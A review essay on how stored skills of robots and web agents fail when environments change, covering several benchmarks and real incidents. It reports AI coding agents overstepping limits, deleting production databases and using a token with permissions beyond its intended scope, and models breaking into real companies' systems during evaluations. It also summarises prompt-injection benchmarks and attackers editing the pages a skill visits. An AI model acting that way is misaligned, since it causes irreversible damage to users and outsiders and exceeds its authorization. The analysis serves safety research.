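Training for the worst case can make an agent too cautious in ordinary conditions, especially if the worst case is rare. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, assign a probability to each possible set of dynamics and control the average of the worst outcomes. This average is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). With ε = 0.1, it is the average loss in the worst tenth of runs. Their method, OC3, solves

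$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}[L]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_v\Big\{v+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,L-v)\big]\Big\}\le\zeta$$

L is the loss, the discounted reward with its sign reversed, and θ contains the parameters of the options. The left side of the constraint is the CVaR, and ζ is its limit. The agent samples dynamics and runs its options, then updates their policies, their stopping rules and the policy that chooses among them. The method doesn't learn the options' start sets. A multiplier on the constraint rises when the CVaR exceeds ζ.

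The worst tenth of runs differs from the runs with the worst tenth of dynamics. Suppose the ledge is icy on one day in ten, and the loss is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The robot falls on 2.7% of all crossings, and about a third of those falls happen on dry days. The worst tenth of crossings includes every fall, so the CVaR is about 0.27. A limit on the CVaR therefore restricts bad luck and bad dynamics together, without separately limiting the risk on an icy day.

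Hiraoka and colleagues trained three simulated robots, each in one setting where the dynamics varied over a continuous range and a simpler one where they took either common or rare values. In the continuous setting for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, torso mass ranged from 1 to 13, ground friction from 0.1 to 3.1 and joint damping from 1 to 11, in the simulator's units. They set ζ to the best CVaR that any of three comparison methods reached. OC3 met this limit in 213 of 216 training runs.

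OC3 also earned more on average than the two methods that trained only for bad outcomes, which is evidence that training only for the worst case reduces performance in normal conditions. OC3 did better in the worst tenth of runs than a method that trained for the average.

For example, a one-legged hopping robot had to get past a block of ice on ground that was usually rough and occasionally slippery. The robot trained for average performance leaned forward as it ran. It cleared the block on rough ground, but slipped and fell when friction dropped from 2.0 to 0.1. The OC3 robot kept its body upright. On rough ground it hopped onto the block and slid across. On slippery ground it avoided falling by stopping in front of the block, which left the task unfinished.

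Hiraoka and colleagues also widened or narrowed the range of dynamics after training. OC3 outperformed the average-trained method when the range was wide. This tests changed dynamics, but the constraint applies to lost reward, not to a separate safety cost. They also note that their assumed probabilities may be wrong and that the method doesn't correct them with new observations.

### Predicting the risk of a skill

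A start set either includes a state or excludes it. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, instead estimate the probability that a given skill will lead to a safety violation from a given state. In their method, Safe Skill Planning, a skill is a list of ten numbers that a network decodes into ten actions. The robot performs these in order before choosing its next skill. Because the decoder uses only the ten numbers, a robot that starts to slip on the second action still carries out the remaining eight unless it violates a safety rule first.

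The risk predictor learns from recorded demonstrations. If a violation follows within ten steps, the combination of state and skill counts as unsafe. The other combinations count as unlabelled, not safe, because a robot may be about to fall when the ten steps end. With λ as the estimated share of combinations that are unsafe, the predictor minimizes

$$\lambda L_1(D^p)+\max\big(0,\;L_0(D^u)-\lambda L_0(D^p)\big)$$

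Here Dᵖ holds the known unsafe examples and Dᵘ the unlabelled ones. L₁ is the error from treating examples as unsafe, and L₀ is the error from treating them as safe. The subtraction corrects for unsafe examples hidden among the unlabelled ones.

Before acting, the robot samples 512 skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, fits a distribution to them and samples again from that distribution. After six rounds, it draws a skill from the final distribution. The risk predictor keeps learning from new experience, so it could adjust to changed dynamics, but only as the robot records new violations.

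Zhang and Guo tested four simulated robots and counted a violation when a robot toppled over or hit the ground with its head. Their table gives the average reward per time step divided by the total number of violations in training, multiplied by 1,000. They report no success or collision rates.

| Robot | Safe Skill Planning | Recovery RL | CPQ | SMBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 | 13.12 | 11.80 | 28.68 |
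| Cheetah | 173.72 | 146.30 | 92.25 | 147.00 |
| Hopper | 8.86 | 7.10 | 6.21 | 5.74 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Recovery RL switches to a backup policy in risky states, CPQ penalizes actions that its cost estimates mark as unsafe, and SMBPO uses a learned model of the dynamics to avoid unsafe states. Safe Skill Planning had the best ratio of reward to violations for three robots, although its lead on Humanoid was only 0.01 over three runs. A high ratio doesn't guarantee few violations, because a robot with four times the reward and four times the violations gets the same score. The experiments didn't change the dynamics or the scene, so they show that the predictor helps a robot learn, but they don't show that the predictor can detect when an old skill has become dangerous.

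### Adapting a skill around moving obstacles

*Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues, 2026) keeps one demonstrated movement and changes its path when obstacles move. The method, Dist-GPRL, represents the movement by 15 points along each of six axes of position and orientation. It adjusts the points in three overlapping groups, and a statistical model of the demonstration keeps neighbouring points moving together. During training, the robot loses reward when it comes too close to an obstacle, as measured by a distance map that updates as objects move. A separate term guides the robot towards positions that a motion planner has marked as safe.

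In one task, a robot arm pushed a moving cube to a goal while avoiding another moving cube. In the other, it removed one of two bars from a moving conveyor. Each method had 100 simulated runs per task, and the bar task also had ten runs on a real robot. Each cell gives the success rate, then the collision rate.

| Method | Cube, simulated | Bar, simulated | Bar, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRL | 18% / 68% | 44% / 54% | 10% / 70% |
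| ProMP-RRL | 5% / 3% | 11% / 8% | 0% / 20% |
| Dist-GPRL, all points at once | 64% / 30% | 78% / 11% | 50% / 20% |
| Dist-GPRL without safe positions | 77% / 9% | 93% / 3% | 70% / 20% |
| Dist-GPRL without distance rewards | 79% / 12% | 90% / 7% | 60% / 30% |
| Dist-GPRL | 89% / 5% | 98% / 1% | 90% / 10% |

Dist-GPRL builds on GPRL, which has no information about distances to obstacles. ProMP-RRL learns corrections to an average of 20 demonstrations. It had the fewest collisions in the cube task, but only because it mostly stayed away from the cube, so a low collision rate means little without the success rate.

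The 10% collision rate on the real robot comes from one collision in ten runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Haque and colleagues say their method gives no formal safety guarantee and depends on accurate sensors.

The study deliberately changed only the scene. Moving from simulation to a real arm probably changed the dynamics somewhat, but it also changed the sensing, so the results can't separate the two effects. The robot's inputs include its distance from obstacles and the positions of the object and the goal, so it can respond to a bar that has moved. It has no input for weight or friction, so a heavier bar in the usual place would look the same until the arm began to lift it.

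## How the stored skills of software agents break

Software agents can meet the same kind of hidden change as the robot arm with a heavier bar. After an update, a button may look the same but do something else. These agents use a language model to read a page or screen, choose an action such as a click, and read the result. Many save sequences of actions that worked. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on libraries of such sequences, 103 of them from 2026.

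### Functions, notes and instruction files

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, stored its skills as code, and several web agents now do the same. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ASI (agent skill induction). When a language model judges that the agent has completed a task, ASI turns parts of the recorded actions into Python functions and has the agent repeat the task with them. ASI adds a function to its library if the agent succeeds again using that function and every call changes the page. Passing these checks is evidence that the function works on the site as it was that day.

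One ASI function opens a shop's customer reviews by clicking the links "Marketing" and "All Reviews". The code contains both names, so renaming either link can break it. Another function searches for a product, but the agent supplies the search box's identifier with each call, so the function can still work after the box has moved. *SkillWeaver* (2025) also stores Python functions. Its agent explores a website, proposes skills to practise, and tests and debugs the code it writes.

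Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores notes that the agent reads as guidance but doesn't execute. Wang and colleagues print several that AWM generated for one shopping site. In one note, the agent types a product name into element 621 and clicks element 478. In another, it uses elements 565 and 570 for the same steps. The numbers identify items on a particular page, so they can be wrong even on other pages of the same site. Unlike a function with the number in its code, an agent reading the note can notice that element 621 isn't a search box and look for the right one.

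A more recent format is a folder containing an instruction file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. The agent reads a short description to decide whether the skill is relevant, and opens the full instructions only if it is. Li notes that these folders work with different language models but depend on how well each model follows prose instructions.

All these skills depend on conditions that may appear nowhere in the skill itself. The table gives an example of each.

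| Condition | Code function | Workflow note | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | The "Marketing" link still leads to the reviews | Element 621 is still the search box | The screens still come in the described order |
| Interface | Pressing Enter still starts the search | Clicking a result still opens the product | Commands still accept the same arguments |
| Version | The browser software still runs the code | The agent's "click" and "fill" actions still work the same way | The computer has compatible versions of the tools |
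| Permissions | The account can still open the page | The account has the same role as in the recorded run | The user still lets the agent run the scripts |
| Defaults | Fields that the function leaves alone keep their old values | Steps missing from the note are still unnecessary | Settings missing from the file are still suitable |

Permissions and defaults are the easiest conditions to overlook. If a function never touches a menu, an engineer reading its code would see no reason to check the menu's default setting. Some newer systems, such as SkillOps, store conditions like these with the skill.

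### The same call with a different effect

An update to a website can change its dynamics while leaving the stored skill untouched.

Suppose an agent has a function that shares a report with colleagues by opening it, clicking "Share" and clicking "Confirm". When the agent learned the function, the sharing window defaulted to "my team". After an update, the default is "anyone with the link", so the same function call now makes the report public.

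For an agent that reads the menu, the updated window can fairly be called a new state under the same dynamics, because the menu shows a different setting. The function, however, uses only the report's name and the positions of two buttons. Given only that information, the situations before and after the update are identical, but the same call has different results. The default setting is therefore a hidden parameter, like a patient's insulin sensitivity, unless the agent reads the menu before confirming.

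Software changes can also be much larger than the ice on the ledge, which moved 1.9 percentage points of probability at each step. An update can move all of it, so that a click that always opened the order list now never does. The L1 distance for that click is 2, the largest possible, and the simulation lemma puts no useful limit on how much worse the skill can perform. But the same update may leave most other clicks unchanged, so a list of the buttons and pages each skill uses helps an engineer more than an estimate of how much the site has changed overall.

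Wang and colleagues tested some of ASI's skills on unfamiliar sites. One function, created on a test shop, sorted products by choosing from a drop-down menu, but the retailer Target's website opens a side panel instead. The agents often noticed the mismatch and rarely tried the old function. The researchers used only requests for information, avoiding purchases and password changes, and they left out administrative and software-development sites because of the greater safety concerns. The tests therefore provide little evidence about skills whose mistakes could do serious harm. Agents may also be less likely to notice a mismatch after an upgrade to the site where they learned their skills than on a site that is obviously different, such as Target's.

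### SkillShift-Bench

In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) tested upgrades of this kind with 355 tasks on three programs: GitLab, for managing software projects; Magento, for running online shops; and WordPress, for publishing websites. Agents learned skills on one version of a program and used them on another. GitLab went from version 12.0 to 16.0 and Magento from 1.9 to 2.4. WordPress kept the same database but got a new theme.

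The researchers did not change any task's goal, the objects it involved (such as particular orders or posts), the functions needed to complete it, or the test for success. They also checked by hand that every task still had a solution in every condition, so an agent couldn't fail because a feature had disappeared.

Chen and colleagues call the first change, the new version or theme itself, a *contextual shift*. It moves menus, pages and controls. A *perceptual shift* changes fonts, spacing and the underlying page code, including the labels that scripts use to find buttons, but not what the page can do. This mainly changes the observations of an agent that reads the page, but it changes the dynamics for a function that finds a button by one of those labels, because the same call no longer presses the button. In an *execution shift*, a pop-up covers the page once per task and blocks every click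 until the agent closes it.

The researchers applied the perceptual and execution shifts to both the original and the changed sites. They tested AWM, ASI, SkillWeaver and WALT. WALT turns a website's functions into tools and, where it can, replaces clicks with direct web addresses or calls to the site's programming interface. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | AWM | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT |
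|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 50.07 | 53.65 | 35.13 | 46.82 |
| Original site, altered page code | 43.35 | 48.80 | 28.75 | 43.53 |
| Original site, pop-up | 22.45 | 24.43 | 15.63 | 25.46 |
| Changed site | 41.28 | 41.84 | 17.80 | 41.17 |
| Changed site, altered page code | 37.65 | 33.19 | 13.85 | 32.74 |
| Changed site, pop-up | 16.90 | 15.79 | 9.71 | 19.09 |

ASI's success rate fell from 53.65% to 41.84% on the changed site, and to 15.79% when a pop-up also interrupted the task. Across the original and changed sites combined, 9.83% of skill calls failed without further disturbance, 16.70% with altered page code and 27.60% with pop-ups. These failure rates exclude AWM because its agent doesn't call its notes as functions.

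The results are averages over DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, three language models from 2025. Today's best models would probably complete more of the tasks. GPT-5 mini did best of the three overall, but its success rate fell from 46.3% on the original sites to 20.2% on the changed sites with pop-ups.

### How much of the loss comes from the skills

Much of ASI's loss can't have come from outdated skills, because its agents seldom used any. They made 0.18 skill calls per task on the original sites and 0.05 on the changed sites with pop-ups, so at most 18% and 5% of tasks, respectively, involved a stored skill. Even if the agent had gone from success to failure on all of those tasks, they would explain only about 23 of the 38 points that ASI lost. The other 15 points come from tasks where the agent used no stored skills in either condition. Chen and colleagues report no results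 for an agent without a library, which would have shown how much harder the changes made the tasks.

SkillWeaver relied more on its library, with 1.35 calls per task. Its success rate fell by about half on the changed sites, from 35.13% to 17.80%, but the failure rate of its skill calls rose only from zero to 2.03%. A low failure rate is weak evidence that skills still do what the task needs, because a function can run without an error and still leave the agent on the wrong page.

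The researchers also examined Magento tasks that ASI, using GPT-5 mini, completed in the original condition but failed after a change. In 26 of 29 such failures with pop-ups, the agent ran out of steps. In one, it was looking for reviews containing the word "decent" when a pop-up blocked its clicks and they timed out. The agent asked whether it could proceed but never closed the pop-up. With altered page code, the agent ran out of steps in 9 of 10 failures. In one, a filter that had been a menu now appeared as a table heading, and the agent kept trying to select from it.

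On the upgraded site, the agent ran out of steps in 6 of its 13 failures and stopped early in the other 7. One task asked for the total value of the last five completed orders. On the old version, the agent opened the order list and gave the right total in five steps. On the new version, it reported an out-of-date figure in its first action, without opening the list. A monitor that checks for errors or long delays would catch an agent stuck behind a pop-up but would miss this failure.

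### Choosing again from an unchanged library

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss without changing the stored skills. Their method, masked prior-guided candidate reranking (MPCR), adds a check before each action. The language model proposes two actions, which may be ordinary clicks or calls to stored skills. The program then checks whether each action's target exists on the current page, is visible and enabled, and has nothing covering it. Each action gets a score for its relevance, likely progress and readiness, minus a penalty for risk. An action with a missing target loses points but remains a candidate, because the agent may only need to scroll. Finally, the language model receives the check results, compares the two actions and picks one.

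With GPT-5 mini and the same ASI library, MPCR raised average success from 37.90% to 41.26%. The largest gain was on the original sites with pop-ups, from 26.68% to 33.23%. On the changed sites without further disturbance, success rose only from 42.83% to 43.32%, so the method barely helped with the upgrade itself.

A further test on Magento measured the parts of the method separately. Always taking the model's first proposal gave 32.7% success. Letting the model compare two proposals without any page checks gave 37.0%, and the full method gave 39.2%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from this comparison. The page checks mainly reduced how often the agent used its skills, from an average of 0.68 to 0.24 calls per task. Fewer calls can help safety, since an agent that doesn't start a blocked skill can't leave it half finished. But when pop-ups appeared, the full method reduced calls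 only on the changed site, from 0.18 to 0.04 per task. On the original site, calls rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.39.

The checks wouldn't help with the shared report either, because the "Confirm" button exists, is visible and enabled, and has nothing over it. The model is instructed to avoid destructive or irreversible actions when comparing options, unless the task requires them, but the experiments didn't measure whether this instruction prevented any.

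Chen and colleagues tested whether learning a new library on the changed Magento site would work better. The new library did slightly worse than the old one, with 35.1% against 36.8% under altered page code and 14.9% against 16.7% with pop-ups. The percentages fit a set of 114 tasks, in which case each gap is only two tasks. The comparison also leaves out the changed site without further disturbance, where new skills should help most. It does support the narrower point that a library learned before a pop-up appears is unlikely to contain a way of closing it.

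### What the regret bound assumes

The mathematical support for reranking comes from an idealized method called SWOP. Before each task, SWOP uses its most recent tasks to estimate the value of every action a in every state s, and adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. It then chooses actions with probability

$$\hat\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{\hat Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Here π_ref is the preference from the stored library, Q̂ is the estimated value with its bonus, and α sets how closely the agent follows the library. SWOP can choose an action that the library ranks low if its estimate is high, and can drop a highly ranked action after recent failures.

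*Regret* is the total reward that the agent loses over K tasks compared with the best policy for each task. Let B measure how much the environment changes over that time. It adds up, between one task and the next, the largest change in any reward plus H times the largest L1 change in any transition, where H is the number of steps per task. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

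$$K^{2/3}(B+1)^{1/3}$$

The average loss per task is then at most about ((B+1)/K)^{1/3}, where K is the number of tasks. If one redesign completely reroutes a click in a ten-step task, B is 20 however many tasks follow. The bound then halves each time K grows eightfold. If the site changes by a similar amount before every task, B grows as fast as K and the bound no longer shrinks.

The proof assumes that the environment changes only between tasks, so it doesn't cover an update that arrives halfway through one. The sets of states and actions must be finite and fixed, and the library's preferences must give every action a nonzero probability. Someone must also choose in advance how many recent tasks to use, and that choice depends on B, so in practice they must know how much the site will change. The "best policy" in the comparison is also penalized for departing from the library's preferences,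 so the standard is easier to meet when the library is out of date.

The bound applies to SWOP but not to MPCR, which doesn't estimate transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues use SWOP to guide the design and rely on experiments for the rest. The bound also doesn't guarantee safety, because it limits lost reward over many tasks but doesn't separately limit cost. The bonus encourages the agent to try actions whose effects it doesn't know, so the agent might waste a click on an unfamiliar search button or destroy data with an unfamiliar delete button.

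### Why unmaintained libraries decay

A skill library can also get worse without any single large update. Li argues that passing a test once doesn't ensure that a skill stays correct, because tasks, tools, language models and safety rules change after the test. A skill may do the wrong thing even though it still runs without errors. As a remedy, Li describes keeping each test and rerunning it, then removing or quarantining skills that no longer pass.

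Repair is harder if nobody recorded why a skill entered the library. Ordinary version control shows who edited a file and when, but not which run or test justified storing it. PSN, a system in Li's survey, undoes a change to its skills if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. With only three tasks, a single new failure can trigger this, so PSN will undo some good changes by chance. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and damage a working skill by rewriting a correct instruction after a slip in following it.

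Libraries also become harder to search as they grow, and outdated skills that nobody removes add to their size. In a controlled test that Li reports, an agent selected the right skill at least 96% of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills, 78% of the time from 128, and 64% from 256. When researchers switched off AutoRefine's periodic pruning and merging, its library grew to 4.5 times the size, the share of skills in use fell from 71% to 8%, and success on a travel-planning test fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. These experiments measure the effects of clutter. Li offers mostly argument about the effects of changed tools and websites, for which SkillShift-Bench provides more direct evidence.

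Software testers have long faced the same problem. They record scripts that click through a website to check that it works, and the scripts break when the site changes. According to the studies that Chen and colleagues cite, the usual causes are changed labels in the page code and rearranged pages, and removed features are a less common cause. Testers respond by using labels that are less likely to change, or tools that find the intended button again from its appearance or position on the page. These repairs should also work for stored functions, but they don't cover everything. An agent decides for itself when to use a skill and may pick one that no longer fits, whereas a test script runs when a tester starts it. A broken test also alerts an engineer, while an agent's broken skill may be acting on someone's real account.

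### Failed tasks and harmful ones

SkillShift-Bench measures completed tasks, steps, skill calls and failed calls, but not unwanted changes to a site. The agent that kept clicking behind a pop-up wasted ten steps and probably altered nothing, while the agent that reported an old sales total gave its user a false figure to act on, yet each counts as one failed task. The function that made a report public might count as a success if the test checked only whether colleagues could open it. When success falls from 53.65% to 15.79%, harm could therefore decrease, if most agents get stuck, or increase, if they finish the wrong action.

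## When an outdated software skill does harm

After a website update, the function that shares a report may fail harmlessly or do damage. If the update removes the "Share" button, the function stops with an error. If "Confirm" now only saves a draft, the function finishes but nobody receives the report. If the default audience has become "anyone with the link", strangers with the link can open the report as well as colleagues.

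| Outcome | What the update changed | Does the agent get an error? | Can colleagues open the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill stops | The "Share" button is gone | Yes | No |
| The skill does nothing useful | "Confirm" saves a draft | No | No |
| The skill does harm | The default audience is public | No | Yes |

A program that checks for errors would catch only the missing button. A test of whether colleagues can open the report would also catch the unsent draft, but the public report would pass both checks. Stopping with an error can also do harm. For example, a function that deletes the old version of a report before uploading the new one would lose the report if the upload button had moved.

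The harm is worse when nobody can undo the action. An agent can switch the report back to "my team", but it can't retrieve copies that strangers have downloaded. Broad permissions also increase the risk, since an account that can share only within the company can't make a report public, whatever the default setting is. A skill that identifies its target by name is also riskier, because a name such as "main database" may later refer to a different system. And an agent that judges success only by whether it finished the task will keep using the harmful skill.

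### A clean-up command with a new target

In February 2026 a coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the live systems behind an online course platform while cleaning up duplicates. Alexey Grigorev, the platform's founder, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). He was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems from written descriptions. Terraform lists the systems it manages in a *state file*, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list.

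Grigorev was setting up a new website. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice. He had also changed computers and left the state file, Terraform's record of the existing systems, on the old one. Without that file, Terraform started to build the systems again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and the agent began deleting them one by one.

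Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the live platform. It then gave up on deleting items one at a time and proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner method. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't intervene. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic backups. The cloud provider found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

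The danger depended on the state file and was not visible in the command's text. The command should have removed the duplicates with the evening's first state file, but it ran with the older one and removed the platform. Beatrice Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026), a report in Fortune, likewise traces the loss to a setup mistake that confused what was real with what was safe to delete. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform and restores one each night to test it.

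### A staging task that deleted live data

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database and backups on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026). A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Founder Jer Crane says in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that the deletion took nine seconds and required one call to the cloud provider.

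The agent had a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it without asking. It used an access token that, Techzine reports, was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions. Crane put more weight on such weaknesses than on the agent's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The provider's interface let a single call erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.

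When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. Whatever the cause, the deletion couldn't have reached live data if the agent's token had worked only in staging.

Amazon similarly blamed a December 2025 outage on an engineer's role that had broader permissions than intended. According to The Decoder, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which is a common way to repair a test system but takes a live one offline.

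These accounts show how a familiar procedure does damage when it runs on the wrong system. None of them mentions a library of learned skills, but a stored skill could do damage in the same way.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during exercises that should have run in isolation. Their prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, a fictional company's name matched a real web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, the shared name led it to the real one, and it broke into that company's systems.

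Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything they reached was simulated. In a follow-up that September, it withdrew this explanation as too simple. The model that attacked the real company had recognized it as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

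Another model kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In replays, clearer evidence hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent can therefore carry on despite good evidence that a safety precondition has failed, so a method that only supplies such evidence may not be enough.

### How often this happens

The accounts from Grigorev and PocketOS can't show how often such commands do harm, because nobody knows how many similar commands did what their users wanted. They are also biased toward failures that people notice. The owner of a deleted database soon notices the loss and may write about it, while a report shared too widely can stay public for years before anyone realizes.

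In its investigation, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. These numbers describe one company's tests and training, so they don't give a rate for agents that manage ordinary firms' servers. Incidents may also go unreported, since the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

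The number of known incidents depends on who assigns the cause. Before a March 2026 meeting about outages of Amazon's shopping site, an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to press reports that Nolan summarizes. Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This resembles a failure caused by an outdated skill because the written instructions no longer fitted the system, but a person carried them out, and Amazon classes the incident as user error.

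Incident databases have the same problem. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. Someone counting incidents by cause would put this one in a different category after reading Crane's account.

### Skills that break the rules from the start

A skill can also be unsafe before anything changes. Suppose a company requires its agents to ask before submitting a form, but one agent submits a form without asking. The task succeeds, so a method that learns from successful tasks may store a skill that leaves out the step of asking.

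In *SkillHarness*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by checking learned skills against the policies of ST-WebAgentBench, a set of tasks in GitLab and in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. The policies cover matters such as user consent and which pages an agent may visit. Of the skills learned by ASI, 12 of 16 broke at least one policy, as did 17 of 39 from SkillWeaver and 1 of 46 from SkillHarness, the researchers' own method.

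The paper's abstract describes this as a 57.1% reduction, which understates it. The shares for ASI and SkillWeaver, 75.0% and 43.6%, average 59.3%, and SkillHarness's share is 2.2%. That is a drop of 57.1 percentage points, or about 96%. It is unclear how the researchers classified the skills, because the paper describes the check as a manual review in one place and as a language model's analysis in another. The comparison also counts skills that already broke rules when the agent learned them, so it doesn't measure how many safe skills a later update would make unsafe.

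### Risk guards and fresh planning

SkillHarness stores skills in two layers. The upper layer describes a strategy in words, including action sequences that have worked, the signs that each is complete, and lessons from failed attempts. The lower layer holds short action templates, such as clicking a button or filling in a field, with blanks for the details of the current page.

The upper layer also contains *risk guards*. While the agent practises, its planner, a language model, notes any step that might break the written safety policy. SkillHarness turns these notes into conditions that name an action, the evidence the agent must check first, and what to do if the evidence is missing. For example, a guard might require the user's consent before the agent submits data. Without a written policy, SkillHarness doesn't store these notes.

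During a task, the planner receives up to three relevant strategies, with up to three guards for each. It chooses one small step at a time and predicts the visible change it should cause. If a stored template suits the page, the agent fills in the blanks and runs it. Otherwise, the planner drops the template and the language model generates the action from scratch. The model also takes over if the agent can't fill in the blanks or a template fails repeatedly. After each step, the planner compares the new page with its prediction, and after two failures in a row it must try something else.

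In the report-sharing example, fresh planning could help the agent find a "Share" button that had moved. Comparing the result with the prediction could reveal that "Confirm" had only saved a draft. But this comparison wouldn't reveal that the report had become public, because the page would show, as predicted, that colleagues now had access. Only a guard that made the planner check who else could open the report would reveal the problem.

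The guards are text in the planner's prompt, so they work only if the model follows them. A written contract, by contrast, could be checked by ordinary software before a skill runs. Some guards may also be left out of the prompt, because SkillHarness can write up to five for a skill but shows the planner at most three by default.

Fresh planning can also be risky. Grigorev's agent and the PocketOS agent both did damage when they improvised a way around an obstacle. Chen, Yi and colleagues accept that fresh planning makes an agent's actions more variable, but they consider it safer in unfamiliar conditions because the model can interpret new warnings. That is reasonable if the worst result is a wasted click, but an agent should stop and ask someone if its next step might delete a database.

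### More completed tasks, and more broken rules

ST-WebAgentBench measures the share of tasks an agent completes and the share it completes without breaking a policy. The difference is the share of tasks in which the agent reached its goal but broke a policy. GPT-5.4 handled the learning, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini carried out the tasks. In one setting, the agents learned from training tasks, and in the other, they practised on goals they had chosen themselves, for 30 rounds per site.

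| Setting | Method | Completed | Completed within policy | Completed but broke a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | No skills | 17.5% | 14.2% | 3.3% |
| Training tasks | ASI | 21.3% | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Training tasks | SkillHarness | 38.9% | 31.3% | 7.6% |
| Own practice goals | No skills | 15.3% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Own practice goals | SkillWeaver | 12.3% | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| Own practice goals | SkillHarness | 33.2% | 26.4% | 6.8% |

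SkillHarness more than doubled the share of tasks that the agent completed within policy, but it also roughly doubled the share that the agent completed while violating a policy. About one in five completed tasks involved a violation, compared with 19% and 25% for agents without skills. SkillHarness therefore mainly helped the agent complete more tasks, with little or no improvement in how often completed tasks involved violations. These figures exclude violations in tasks that the agent failed.

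Almost all the stored skills complied with the policies, so most of the violations probably came from how the agent used those skills or from steps it planned from scratch. Reviewing a skill library can't rule out either kind of violation.

### Changed interfaces and hostile instructions

Only one of the four benchmarks, OpenApps, tests changes to the interface. Agents learned skills in a set of simple applications and then used them under five conditions: the original interface, pop-ups, misleading text on controls, navigation labels that led to different pages, and a mixture of these changes. The altered navigation is the clearest dynamics shift, because a function that clicks the same label now opens a different page.

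On the original interface, skills from SkillHarness and SkillWeaver achieved their intended effect about equally often, but SkillWeaver's rate fell more sharply when the interface changed. The comparison is weakened because SkillHarness's rate counts calls to short templates, while SkillWeaver's counts calls to whole functions, which have more steps that can go wrong. SkillHarness can also skip a template that doesn't fit the page, which removes some likely failures from the count. Both rates measure only whether a skill achieved its intended effect, so they can't be used to tell whether it did any harm.

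The other two benchmarks, WASP and OS-Harm, test whether an agent obeys hostile instructions that outsiders placed in the content it reads. These aren't dynamics shifts, because the software responds to each action as before. On WASP, after learning from training tasks, agents with SkillHarness fell for 2.5% of the attacks, compared with 20.0% for agents without skills and 67.5% for agents with ASI. In a further comparison of models, the rate was zero with Qwen3.6-plus but 31.8% with MAI-UI-8B, a small model that follows instructions less reliably.

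The researchers also removed parts of SkillHarness one at a time, but only on WASP.

| Version | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8% | 1.2% |
| Without updates to the library | 77.4% | 0.0% |
| Without guards, lessons and success patterns | 76.2% | 10.8% |
| Without the strategy layer | 78.6% | 4.8% |
| Without action templates | 79.8% | 1.2% |

The full benchmark has 84 tests, so 1.2% is one successful attack and 10.8% is about nine. Removing the guards, lessons and success patterns together did the most damage, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the guards. Removing the action templates changed nothing, so the benefit on this benchmark came from written guidance, not stored actions. That might not be true after an interface change, which none of these tests included.

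Chen, Yi and colleagues note that their method can miss kinds of risk that the agent didn't encounter while learning. An update can create such a risk. For example, if every sharing window during practice defaulted to "my team", the agent would have had little reason to learn a guard against public links.

### When outsiders exploit the drift

An attacker can also change the environment deliberately. If a skill visits a web page that the attacker controls, the attacker can change what the skill does by editing the page, without touching the skill. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, lists this as one of six threats to skill-based agents.

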